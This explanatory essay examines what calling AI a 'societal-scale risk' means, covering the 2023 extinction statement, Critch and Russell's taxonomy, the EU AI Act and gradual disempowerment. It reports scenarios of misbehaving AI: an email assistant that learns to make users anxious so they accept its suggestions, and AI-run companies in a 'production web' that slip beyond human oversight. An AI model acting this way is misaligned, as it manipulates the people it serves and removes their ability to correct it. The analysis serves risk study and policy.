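# AI as a societal-scale risk: what the classification means and how governments could act on it

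## What does "societal-scale risk" mean, and where does the phrase come from?

A societal-scale risk is a risk of harm to a whole society, or to so many people that the society as a whole suffers. The phrase became widely known in debates about artificial intelligence on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research and advocacy organisation, published a signed one-sentence statement. The statement, which does not define its terms, reads: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

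### The statement and its signatories

Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among the signatories on the day of release. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers who shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and the chief executives of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The third Turing laureate, Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, had not signed, and no leader from Meta had, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Signatories from outside the industry included Bill Gates, the environmentalist Bill McKibben, a sitting US congressman and a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs.

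In a short preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the organisers wrote that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks of advanced AI. They intended the one-sentence statement to make this easier and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared the concern, meaning that each would know the others' view and know that the others knew theirs. A statement can achieve this modest aim without giving governments a way to distinguish one risk from another.

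David Krueger, an AI researcher then at the University of Cambridge, had proposed keeping the statement to a single sentence. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that the short form could unite experts who disagreed about particular risks or remedies, and that a long list of interventions "dilutes the message". He gave Fortune a similar account and said he hoped the sentence would prompt others to think about policy (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*). Meyer suspected that the statement succeeded because company heads could sign a text that advertised the power of their products and committed them to nothing. Both explanations may be true. The signatories left open how likely extinction was, which smaller harms belonged in the same class, and what anyone should do about a "global priority".

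### Two readings of one sentence

The word "other" in the sentence classes extinction from AI as a societal-scale risk, like pandemics and nuclear war. But extinction is an outcome, while pandemics and nuclear wars are events whose outcomes vary widely in size. Covid-19 killed millions of people without coming close to ending humanity, and a nuclear war could kill far more and still leave survivors. Readers can therefore take the sentence to mean either that AI might kill everyone and that preventing this deserves the kind of effort that goes into preventing pandemics, or that AI is about as dangerous as a pandemic.

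The security specialist Bruce Schneier signed the statement, but two days after its release he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not believe AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had understood the statement to put AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons "in the same bucket", and he conceded that he should have focused on the word "extinction" rather than the comparison. His case does not show how the hundreds of other signatories read the text, but it does mean that the number of signatures is not a reliable count of people who thought AI might cause human extinction.

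The organisers leaned towards the stronger reading. They put "extinction" in the title of their press release, and their web page is now titled *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*. Yet Hendrycks used "societal-scale" more loosely. Bova's *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* relays an email in which Hendrycks listed "numerous pathways to societal-scale risks from AI". The list included bioweapons deadlier than natural pandemics and a dependence on AI so deep that people could no longer switch it off, but also the global spread of misinformation, a serious harm that falls far short of extinction.

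Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, asked why the signatories had singled out extinction when AI posed other serious societal-scale risks, such as growing inequality and the loss of freedom to governments and corporations that use AI to gain power. Meyer made the same complaint, citing social media, which he said had weakened social bonds without threatening anyone's survival. These critics accept that AI poses societal-scale risks but dispute which of them should come first.

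### Critch and Russell's definition

Researchers had used similar wording before the statement. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022), a set of recommendations for people who write AI standards, warned of impacts that accumulate or compound "at societal scale", as when many small harms add up to a major one over time. On 16 June 2023, less than three weeks after the statement, Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, published an explicit definition in *TASRA: a Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI*. They distinguished harms to individual persons from harms "on the scale of an entire society", which they called societal-scale harms. They also included harms to individuals and groups when "sufficiently widespread". Russell had signed the statement.

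A harm can thus qualify in either of two ways, and Critch and Russell's examples illustrate both. In the "flash crash" of 2010, stock-trading programs from many companies interacted so badly that the US stock market lost more than a trillion dollars of value within minutes, before people stepped in and reversed the damage. This harm qualifies even without casualties because it fell on a system that the whole society relies on. Lead in food illustrates the second way. The amount in any one meal is imperceptible, but a slow build-up can damage the mental health of a large population, and then the institutions that depend on mentally healthy people.

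Critch and Russell found the distinction already "somewhat" present in the draft *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued in March 2022 as guidance for organisations that build or use AI. A diagram of potential harms in the draft separated harm to individuals from "societal harm", and listed harms to systems, such as the financial system and the global supply chain, as a further group. Critch and Russell reprinted the diagram and marked in colour the parts they considered societal-scale. They added a single name for harms that NIST had listed separately, and the rule about widespread harm to individuals.

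This definition covers a very broad class of risks, and prominent researchers have used the term broadly. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which *Science* published in 2024, has a section called "Societal-scale risks". It begins with social injustice and the erosion of social stability, moves on to large-scale crime, automated warfare and pervasive surveillance, and ends with the extinction of humanity. Several of the paper's authors, including Russell, had signed the 2023 statement. These researchers treat extinction as the most extreme societal-scale risk, and most of the risks they include are far less severe. The weak point in the definition is the word "sufficiently". Critch and Russell don't quantify it, so two people who accept their definition can still disagree about whether, for instance, a biased hiring program that half of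 a country's employers use is a societal-scale risk.

### Hazard, severity, likelihood and risk

A few terms from risk analysis help show what the phrase leaves out. Suppose an old dam holds back a reservoir above a town of 2,000 people. The reservoir is the *hazard*, the source of possible harm. *Severity* is the size of the harm if the dam bursts, which in the worst case is 2,000 deaths. *Likelihood* is the chance that it bursts, say 1 in 1,000 in any year. *Risk* combines severity and likelihood. In its draft, NIST called risk "a function of" the adverse impacts of an event and the likelihood of the event, but did not prescribe a formula.

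The simplest way to calculate risk is to multiply severity by probability. For the dam, this gives 2,000 × 1/1,000, or two expected deaths a year. A dangerous road that kills two townspeople every year has the same expected toll, but it can't wipe out the town in a single year. A label such as "societal-scale" captures this difference because it describes only severity. If engineers strengthened the dam until its chance of failure was 1 in 100,000, the risk would fall a hundredfold, but a failure would still threaten the whole town.

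Someone can call the risk from AI societal-scale and still think it very improbable. The 2023 statement names AI as the hazard and sets the severity at its maximum with the word "extinction", but it doesn't give a likelihood.

### Neighbouring terms

"Societal-scale" is one of many terms for the scale of a risk. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) draws on a literature search that used about twenty such terms, including "catastrophic", "existential", "systemic", "structural" and "large-scale". According to *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), writers usually distinguish existential from social risks by how far the harm reaches (scope) and how bad it is (severity).

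Congress defined two of the terms in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, and the definitions are now in the U.S. Code. *Existential risk* is "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". *Global catastrophic risk* is the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization" at the global scale. An earlier Senate bill, which ProPublica's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) summarises, also included the word "destroy" in the second definition. Removing it probably changes little, since anything that destroys civilisation also harms it significantly.

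Congress also defined a third expression, "global catastrophic and existential threats", as threats that may lead to "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure or significant harm to human civilization". Because of the second "or", a failure of infrastructure appears to be enough by itself. The Act's examples include pandemics, nuclear war, supervolcanoes and threats from "emerging technologies". AI is not named among them, but it was one of the six subjects of the first federal assessment under the Act. Pielke (2024) reviewed that assessment in *Global Existential Risks*.

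Many scholars define "existential" more broadly than Congress did. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) applies the term to anything from which humanity could never recover its full potential, including a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also uses recovery as the test. Under its definition, a catastrophe is not existential if humans survive, keep or can rebuild enough of their civilisation, and still have or can regain meaningful control over their own affairs.

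The table applies these definitions to five outcomes.

| Outcome | Societal-scale | Global catastrophic (2022 Act) | Existential (wider sense) | Existential (2022 Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity dies out | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A worldwide dictatorship becomes permanent; everyone lives | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A pandemic kills a tenth of humanity; civilisation recovers | Yes | Yes | No | No |
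| One country's banking system collapses | Yes | No | No | No |
| An explosion kills 100 people in a large country | No | No | No | No |

Each class contains the one to its right. The dictatorship is the least certain case, because a court or agency would first have to decide whether a loss of freedom "sets back" civilisation.

"Catastrophic" without "global" does not fit into this nested set of terms. *The AI Risk Spectrum* defines catastrophic risks as those that allow eventual recovery, so no risk can be both catastrophic and existential, whereas under the 2022 Act every existential risk is also a global catastrophic one. The Act also uses the term "catastrophic incident", which can mean a disaster in a single area of the United States. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) uses "catastrophic" as the general heading for the dangers that concern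 the Center for AI Safety. American AI statutes and bills tie "catastrophic risk" to a number of casualties or an amount of damage. If that number is low, the explosion in the table's last row is legally catastrophic even though the country as a whole hardly feels it. A slow loss of public trust might harm a whole society without causing any casualties. The legal and societal-scale classes therefore overlap, but neither contains the other.

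"Systemic risk" overlaps with "societal-scale risk," but its meaning varies. In the EU's AI Act, it is a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose AI models. A flash crash caused by trading programs like those of 2010 would be societal-scale for Critch and Russell, but it would fall outside the Act's definition because those programs were not general-purpose AI models. Elsewhere, "systemic" means harm to a system. Researchers affiliated with UC Berkeley used it in this sense when they commented on NIST's draft, and applied it to the same financial and supply-chain examples that Critch and Russell later called societal-scale.

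### What a usable classification needs

An official could not use the 2023 sentence to decide whether a given AI risk is societal-scale, and could only sometimes use Critch and Russell's definition. The official would first need a list of the harms that count. Counting only deaths would exclude the flash crash, while counting injustice would include a great deal of ordinary software.

The next step is to set thresholds for size and likelihood. "A whole society" is a poor measure of size, since harm to everyone in Iceland would affect about 400,000 people, while harm to one per cent of China's population would affect 14 million. The definitions in the 2022 Act contain no figures. Pielke quotes the federal assessment as finding "no accepted determination" of what would make a health risk from climate change globally catastrophic, although another report had already set the threshold at a quarter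 of the population, or about two billion people worldwide. The dam example shows why a likelihood threshold is also needed, because without one a remote possibility and a probable disaster receive the same label. NIST's staff declined to set thresholds in their draft and left them to the owners of AI systems, industries, communities and regulators.

Finally, classifying a risk as societal-scale must have consequences. NIST describes a threshold as a value that triggers a response, and notes that for unacceptable risks the question becomes whether anyone should build or deploy an AI system at all, rather than how to manage it. A later one-sentence public statement, reproduced in Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, proposes such a response. Its signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, until there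 is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support. The 2023 signatories asked for a "global priority" but did not specify who should act on it or how.

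## Which harms from AI would count?

Officials can choose from several lists of societal-scale harms from AI. Critch and Russell sorted such harms by who is responsible for them. EU legislators defined a similar class by the technology and the kind of damage, and a group of academics collected the large-scale harms they found in the literature. Few people would leave an AI-designed plague off such a list. People disagree mostly about harms that build up over years and have no clear date.

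### Six types, sorted by responsibility

Critch and Russell borrowed their method from safety engineers, who often analyse a possible failure as a tree, with the failure at the root and a condition that might lead to it at each fork. If the branches at every fork cover all the possibilities, so does the whole tree. Critch and Russell acknowledge that completeness alone doesn't make a classification useful, since sorting harms by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month would also be complete. They chose to sort harms by who is responsible because this suggests where to look for new risks and which policies might prevent them.

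The classification starts with societal-scale harms that AI brings about and separates them by whether a unified group, such as a company, an army or a social movement, is primarily accountable for creating the technology. If there is no such group, the case falls under *diffusion of responsibility*. The flash crash of 2010 is an example, because it arose from the interaction of many companies' trading programs.

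"TASRA: a Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI" classifies a harm as *bigger than expected* when the technology has a unified creator that did not expect it to have a major impact on society. In one of the paper's stories, a chatbot that helps people talk about stress does well in a six-month trial, and then more than half of people in their twenties start using it. It often advises them to "get some distance from their stressors". Friends who receive the same advice take it more seriously than the people in the trial did, and they leave their jobs and colleges together.

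Other creators expect their technology to have a major impact but pose no substantial risk, and it turns out *worse than expected*. Critch and Russell imagine an email assistant that suggests replies and learns from the ones users accept. Users accept more suggestions when the assistant makes them nervous about offending people, so it learns to make them nervous, and over several years a large part of the population becomes anxious and distrustful.

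If the creators did expect a substantial risk, the next question is whether they meant to harm anyone. Those who did not, but went ahead for profit or influence, showed *wilful indifference*. Critch and Russell call intentional harm *state weaponisation* if the creators were mainly acting for a state, as in war, civil war or law enforcement. Otherwise they call it *criminal weaponisation*, which includes terrorism.

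The tree mainly shows that only the two kinds of weaponisation involve someone who wants the harm to happen. It has two weaknesses. First, its questions concern the creators of a technology, while many criminals misuse technology that others made. Critch and Russell's own example is a program for piloting delivery drones that someone modifies so the drones carry explosives. This case fits under criminal weaponisation only if the person who modified the program counts as its creator. Second, the tree starts from a harm that is already societal in scale, so it can help officials find harms but not decide whether they are large enough to count.

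### The production web

Critch and Russell's story of a "production web" shows how AI could ruin a society without a culprit. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing companies turn it into "management assistants", programs that read a firm's accounts and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can do most of their work, including supervising their staff. One company builds a version that can write software and improve the assistants. Within a few years, machines can do almost any job faster and more cheaply than people.

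For a while, most people gain. Products become cheaper, quality of life rises in almost every country, and some people who lose their jobs receive enough severance pay to retire. Firms that keep human staff can't match their rivals' prices, so they close. The automated firms prefer to trade with one another because they negotiate faster. Eventually a group of them in materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing can supply all its own needs and operate without any human involvement.

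These companies pursue profit, size, market share and status, goals their software learned by imitating human executives. Auditors can't follow what the companies do, and even their own boards can't tell whether they serve humanity or merely appease it. By the time people agree that the companies are harmful, people depend on them for basic needs. The companies deplete farmland, drinking water and oxygen. At best, people manage to shut them down and endure decades of hardship. At worst, there is a war with the companies, or humanity dies out.

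Everyone in the story has an ordinary reason for what they do. The researchers publish a useful algorithm, managers adopt it to keep up with competitors, and customers buy cheaper goods. A prosecutor would have nobody obvious to charge, and an inspector who tested one company's software might find nothing wrong, because the danger comes from the pattern of trade.

The story is fiction and shows only that such a harm is conceivable. Its least plausible part is probably that governments fail for so long to intervene while they still can. Critch and Russell respond by comparing it to the fossil fuel industry, which humans built and now find very hard to shut down or even regulate. They add that the same was true of tobacco "for many years", which suggests that governments can catch up with an industry. They worry that an AI industry would move too quickly for governments to catch up.

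### Systemic risk in the EU's AI Act

Article 3 of the EU's 2024 AI Act defines *systemic risk* in four parts.

- "a risk": The Act uses the word in its usual sense, probability combined with severity, but gives no figure for either.
- "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models": A general-purpose model can perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. Its capabilities are "high-impact" if they match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the bar rises as the technology improves. A harm that much weaker models could cause just as easily would not seem to qualify.
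- "having a significant impact on the Union market": This impact may come from the models' reach, meaning how widely people use them. It may also come from "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm need not have happened yet.
- "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain": A flaw in one model can spread to the companies that build products on it, and from them to their customers.

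The market condition is odd because, read literally, it excludes a grave harm to democracy unless that harm also affects trade, though almost any harm on such a scale would. The second part probably excludes more. If half of a country's employers used a biased program built only for hiring, the harm would fall outside the definition however many people it affected. The production web is harder to classify, because its software might well run on the most advanced models, but much of the danger comes from how the companies trade.

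The definition does not require deaths or a sudden event. It remains in the Act after the amendments that EU legislators adopted in July 2026, at least for general-purpose AI, where it is mainly used. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) lists the rules on general-purpose AI among the parts still in place.

Developers of the most advanced models have legal duties to deal with systemic risks. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code published in July 2025 to help them comply, names four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers who sign the code must also draw up a wider list of their own, after considering examples such as risks to public mental health, the environment and democratic processes, and risks from concentrated power. The law firm Gilbert +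 Tobin sees the two lists as an attempt to "split the difference" between a narrow and a broad approach.

Some critics find even this too narrow. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that EU legislators did better in the Digital Services Act, their law on online platforms. The paper distinguishes risks from a single model, from several models together, from models built into platforms, and from models built into institutions. The overlooked risks it lists include interactions among AI agents and large-scale discrimination. The point about interactions is stronger, because the definition ties a risk to the capabilities of models. Discrimination is already among the examples that accompany the definition in Recital 110 of the AI Act.

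### What the academic literature includes

Risto Uuk and colleagues started from the EU definition in their literature survey, *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. They searched three databases and found 1,452 documents after removing duplicates. Three researchers independently screened the titles and abstracts and kept 112 documents, of which 86 passed a closer check. They then quickly reviewed these 86 and identified 13 categories of risk and 50 sources, meaning factors that cause or contribute to a risk.

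A list of weapons and accidents would cover warfare, security, and loss of control over AI systems fairly well. It would miss most of the other ten categories: democracy, discrimination, the economy, the environment, fundamental rights, governance, information, concentrated power, irreversible social change, and harms to non-humans. Harms to non-humans include large-scale harm to animals and the creation of AI systems that can suffer.

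One source of risk is "algorithmic monoculture", in which so many organisations rely on the same model that its mistakes affect them all. Another is automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it. Several concern how hard it is to notice a harm or prove what caused it. Uuk and colleagues conclude that systemic risks usually accumulate and often resemble climate change more than a sudden event.

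The survey is better evidence of what academics discuss than of what AI might do. Uuk and colleagues did not judge whether the risks were plausible, and many of the documents they reviewed had not been through peer review. They also searched for phrases such as "societal harm" and "structural risk", which would tend to find authors who already took a broad view. The 13 categories are also not all harms in the same sense. "Governance" describes the difficulty of regulating AI, which could let other harms go unchecked, and "irreversible change" describes how long a harm lasts. An official could use the taxonomy to check a list of harms for omissions, but would still have to decide which harms to exclude.

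### Sudden and accumulating harms

On a narrow view, only sudden events that kill large numbers of people should count. American AI statutes tend toward this view, since they measure harm by casualties and damage. The narrow view is practical because a sudden disaster has a date, a death toll and often an identifiable cause. It also fits a common way of thinking about the worst risks. The philosopher Toby Ord describes an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event". Geoffrey Hinton told CNN in 2023 that his worries about AI differed from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not think were "existentially serious".

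Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, quotes both men in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* and argues that the division is a mistake. In the usual *decisive* hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, typically because a superintelligent system pursues the wrong goal. In her *accumulative* hypothesis, many AI systems each cause limited damage. The damage spreads and interacts, and society becomes less able to absorb shocks. Eventually a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes a permanent collapse.

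Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent of people own more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Fabricated videos and personalised propaganda have made it hard to know what is true. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and hackers have new ways in through household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Weakened financial markets crash, people who no longer trust their governments riot, and countries drift into war because they are too busy with their own crises to cooperate.

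The scenario still ends with a sudden disaster, and someone who holds the narrow view could count only the cyberattack. Kasirzadeh argues that this would leave out most of the explanation. A government that prepared only for cyberattacks would have ignored the damage that made this one fatal.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, citing Covid-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. This example supports her claim that crises can now spread quickly, but it gives less support to her claim that a collapse could be permanent, because the world economy recovered. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She accepts that the monitoring systems do not yet exist and argues that governments should build them. However,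 she does not say how much damage would bring a society to the critical point, and without some way of telling, a government could not know whether it was close.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in collapse, but people might also lose control of a society that keeps working very well. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states currently serve human interests fairly well. People steer these systems partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think people influence them more, though less visibly, because the systems need people to function.

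In the United States, workers receive about 60 per cent of national income, and consumer spending equals around 70 per cent of it. Businesses therefore have to employ people and make what people want. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. Even a harmful ideology needs enough living followers to spread it. Governments that need their citizens less may respond to them less. States that live on oil revenue, for example, depend less on taxes and tend to be less responsive to their citizens.

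AI could remove the need for human involvement if it did most of the work, made most of the decisions and produced most of the culture. Companies that kept people in charge would lose customers to faster competitors, and countries that did so would fall behind their rivals. People as a whole could lose their influence even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *absolute* disempowerment, people can no longer meet their basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Almost anyone would call that a catastrophe. In *relative* disempowerment, people may be richer than ever, with low crime and good public services, but they no longer have much say in where society is going. This second outcome belongs on the list only if losing influence is a harm in itself. Kulveit and colleagues say it is, because humanity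 could no longer direct its resources towards its own ends. Someone who cares only about health and comfort might disagree, but could lose both if the machines' priorities changed.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if a government taxed AI companies and shared the money among its citizens, it would move the problem without solving it, since people who live on state payments have less influence over the state than people whose taxes pay for it. Companies that profit from replacing workers would also have the money to sway politics and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades.

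In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) finds it implausible that people would put up with this. He objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both describe forces that make matters worse but leave out those that would slow the decline, such as resistance from workers. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also expects the EU's labour protections and the Chinese Communist Party's control of the economy to produce different results from the American market, so he considers a single worldwide slide into powerlessness unlikely.

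Jedlička overstates the case against Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss regulation, protest and even revolution, and give reasons why each might fail. They argue, for example, that a government with AI-run surveillance and security forces could stop unrest before it grew. But he is right that they say little about how organised opposition would develop. His best historical example, the loom-breakers, is not entirely reassuring, because he concedes that their direct impact was often short-lived. Large-scale resistance might also lead to a violent struggle between people who depend on AI and people it has displaced, which would itself be a societal-scale harm. His criticism makes gradual disempowerment look less likely, but it does not show that the harm would be too small or too slow to count.

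### Does the broad view let in everything?

Cars, television and social media all changed whole societies, partly for the worse, but nobody treats them as a risk comparable to nuclear war. If slow harms to culture, trust and the economy count, almost any popular software could qualify as a societal-scale risk. A government that tried to prioritize 13 categories and 50 sources of risk would be unable to focus on the most serious ones, and developers of fairly harmless products would face needless rules.

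Supporters of a broader list also worry about wasted effort. In *EU AI Act*, its comments on the first draft of the EU code, Hugging Face warned that work on the draft's chosen categories would leave risks "more grounded in recent evidence" without enough resources. Hugging Face is a platform for sharing AI models, so it has an interest in how regulators treat them, but the point is fair because a narrow list can direct attention to the wrong things.

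Four criteria could limit a broad list of harms. The European Commission already includes versions of the first three among the characteristics that "contribute" to a systemic risk, but it lets developers decide how to weigh them.

*Spread* is the share of a society that the harm reaches. Some harms appear only at scale. Critch and Russell give the example of a program that suggests going to Central Park for lunch. This may help one person, but a million copies giving the same advice could cause a dangerous crush. Spread alone can't be enough, though, since an app may slightly irritate a billion people.

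*Reversibility* concerns how hard it would be to undo the damage. The Commission's test is whether repair would take "extraordinary effort, resources, or time". The test would exclude many passing nuisances, but it is hard to apply in advance because people may notice only afterwards that they have lost the ability to turn back, as happens in the production web.

Another criterion is *how many systems fail together*. A government can rescue its banks if the government itself still works, and voters can replace a bad government if they still have reliable news. When several such systems fail at once, none is left to repair the others. This criterion works well for accumulating harms but would be a poor requirement for sudden ones, because a disease that killed a tenth of the population would count even if every institution survived.

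The hardest question is whether a harm should count only if AI is necessary for it, or also if AI amplifies it. Counting only harms that could not happen without AI would exclude propaganda and discrimination, which are much older than computers, but also biological weapons, which people made without AI. In its description of the risk from weapons, the Commission instead asks whether a model "significantly" lowers the barriers to an attack or increases its possible impact. The same test could apply to how much worse AI makes propaganda.

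The table applies the criteria to six cases.

| Harm | Spread | Can people undo it? | Systems that fail | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic from a virus designed with AI | Worldwide | No, for the deaths | One or more | Amplifier |
| The production web | Worldwide | Barely | Several | Necessary |
| People grow richer but lose their influence | Worldwide | Uncertain | Several | Necessary |
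| Half of a country's employers use one biased hiring program | National | Partly | One, perhaps more | Amplifier |
| The 2010 flash crash | National | Yes | One, briefly | Necessary, if trading programs count as AI |
| A widely used chatbot gives poor customer service | National | Yes | None | Necessary |

A reasonable rule would include a harm if it is widespread, if AI adds substantially to it, and if it is either very hard to reverse or disables several systems at once. The top three cases then qualify, although the third does so only if one accepts that lost influence is a harm. The chatbot and the flash crash do not qualify. Critch and Russell would include the flash crash, so this rule is stricter than theirs. The hiring program is borderline. It would qualify if the police began to use the same predictions as employers. This happens in another of Critch and Russell's stories, where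 people whom an algorithm labels as likely to be arrested can't find work and turn to theft, which confirms the prediction.

The rule would work only if officials could detect a slow harm before it was complete, and tests of individual models would not be enough for that. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a process with many agents and no defining event, so much of the work of managing it would have to happen in society after companies had released their models. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of national income that goes to workers, the share that AI generates, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much of the most popular culture still comes from people. Labour's share of American income has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century, so a long and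 steep fall would be a warning. It would not be proof, because labour's share can fall for other reasons and people might keep their political power even if it did. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that many of these social systems have no outside standard for measuring how well they serve human interests.

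## Does AI belong in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war?

The 2023 statement listed AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war without explaining why. Whether AI belongs with them depends on the purpose of the class. If the class is a list of things that could kill a large part of humanity, a credible way for AI to cause such a disaster is enough to include it. If governments are supposed to manage everything in the class in a similar way, AI must also resemble a virus or a warhead in how people could control it, which it does only in some respects.

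### RAND's comparison of six hazards

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act requires the US Department of Homeland Security and its disaster agency, FEMA, to assess the gravest risks of the next 30 years. They asked for help from a research centre that RAND, a non-profit policy institute, runs for the department. The centre's report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), compares AI with asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. It describes the worst consequences of each hazard, its likelihood and the quality of the evidence.

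Nuclear war has the largest potential toll of the three hazards in the 2023 statement. Willis and colleagues write that it could kill hundreds of millions of people directly and billions indirectly, and that the ecological damage could lead to human extinction. Published estimates of the chance of a nuclear war this century run from negligible to more than 80 per cent. Scientists understand the weapons' direct effects well. The indirect effects are harder to predict, but scientists have studied them more than the indirect effects of many other catastrophes.

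Willis and colleagues found strong evidence that natural pandemics will increase, but little evidence for assessing the risk from a laboratory accident or a deliberately engineered pathogen. They also note that human behaviour is making pandemics more likely, while better science could make them less severe.

The evidence on AI is the weakest of the three. Willis and colleagues call the likelihood of an AI-enabled catastrophe "deeply uncertain", and found little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling of its likelihood or consequences. They gave no probability for it, in keeping with their general decision not to focus on probabilities. They think the risk from AI is probably rising, like the risks from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, but they could not tell by how much.

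Willis and colleagues list first among AI's consequences that it amplifies other catastrophic risks, including nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They then list harms that AI might cause more directly, such as destabilising governments, economies and infrastructure, or disempowering humanity. The overlap with other risks makes it hard to count AI's harms separately. If terrorists use AI to design a virus, an official could record the deaths under AI or under pandemics, but recording them under both would count them twice. Willis and colleagues partly avoid this problem by putting AI on their chart of hazards twice, once for "AI's effects on existing risks" and once for unaligned artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that matches or exceeds people at most tasks and pursues goals they do not share.

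Only the second of these belongs "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war in the sense of the 2023 statement. The first is a reason to worry more about pandemics and nuclear war, and governments can partly reduce it through measures that don't target AI. For example, a company that sells synthetic DNA can refuse a dangerous order whether a person or a program designed the sequence.

The RAND assessment gives only limited support for comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The department and FEMA chose the six hazards it covers, so AI's inclusion is not a finding. The assessment does establish that AI plausibly belongs on such a list because of what it might do, and that officials know far less about it than about the other five. For response and recovery, it suggests stockpiles of food and medicine and plans to keep the government running in a nuclear war, and faster development of drugs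 and vaccines in a pandemic. The response and recovery entry for AI is "not applicable", because nobody knows which disaster to prepare for. The suggestions for AI concern earlier stages, before response and recovery: building safe systems, keeping people in charge of high-risk decisions, retaining the ability to withdraw a system that goes wrong, or pausing development until there are safety protocols.

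### The Lancet commission's 17 threats

The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, a group of 35 medical and policy experts, presented its report in Berlin on 11 October 2026. The commission considered hundreds of possible threats and kept 17. It placed nuclear conflict and the malicious use of AI at the top, describing both as having "extinction potential" before 2100.

According to the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*, the commission defined threats very broadly, as the largest causes of future health loss that policy can change, including diseases, habits and social conditions. HealthStat.gr's *Αυτές είναι οι μεγαλύτερες απειλές για τη Δημόσια Υγεία*, a Greek report on the launch, gives three criteria for calling a threat catastrophic. It must be able to cause the loss of at least a billion years of healthy life by 2100, there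 must be enough data to model it, and governments must have real scope to reduce it.

The unit is the *disability-adjusted life year* (DALY), which is one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. For each threat, the commission modelled a plausible best future and a plausible worst one, and counted the difference in DALYs between them from 2025 to 2100. *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) quotes the report as equating a billion DALYs with two Covid-19 pandemics. Fifteen threats that could not cause extinction qualified on this basis. They include natural pandemics, climate change, conventional war, smoking, income inequality and obesity, which has the largest avoidable burden at 23.1 billion DALYs.

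The commission multiplied the harm by its probability for both nuclear conflict and AI. The Tribune's *Limiting warming to 1.8°C could prevent loss of 1.89 billion years* reports an avoidable burden of 9.35 billion healthy years for nuclear conflict, with 133 million deaths, and 10.4 billion healthy years for malicious AI. The AI probabilities came from a 2022 forecasting tournament. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) reports that participants with a record of accurate predictions put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.4 per cent, while AI specialists put it at 3 per cent.

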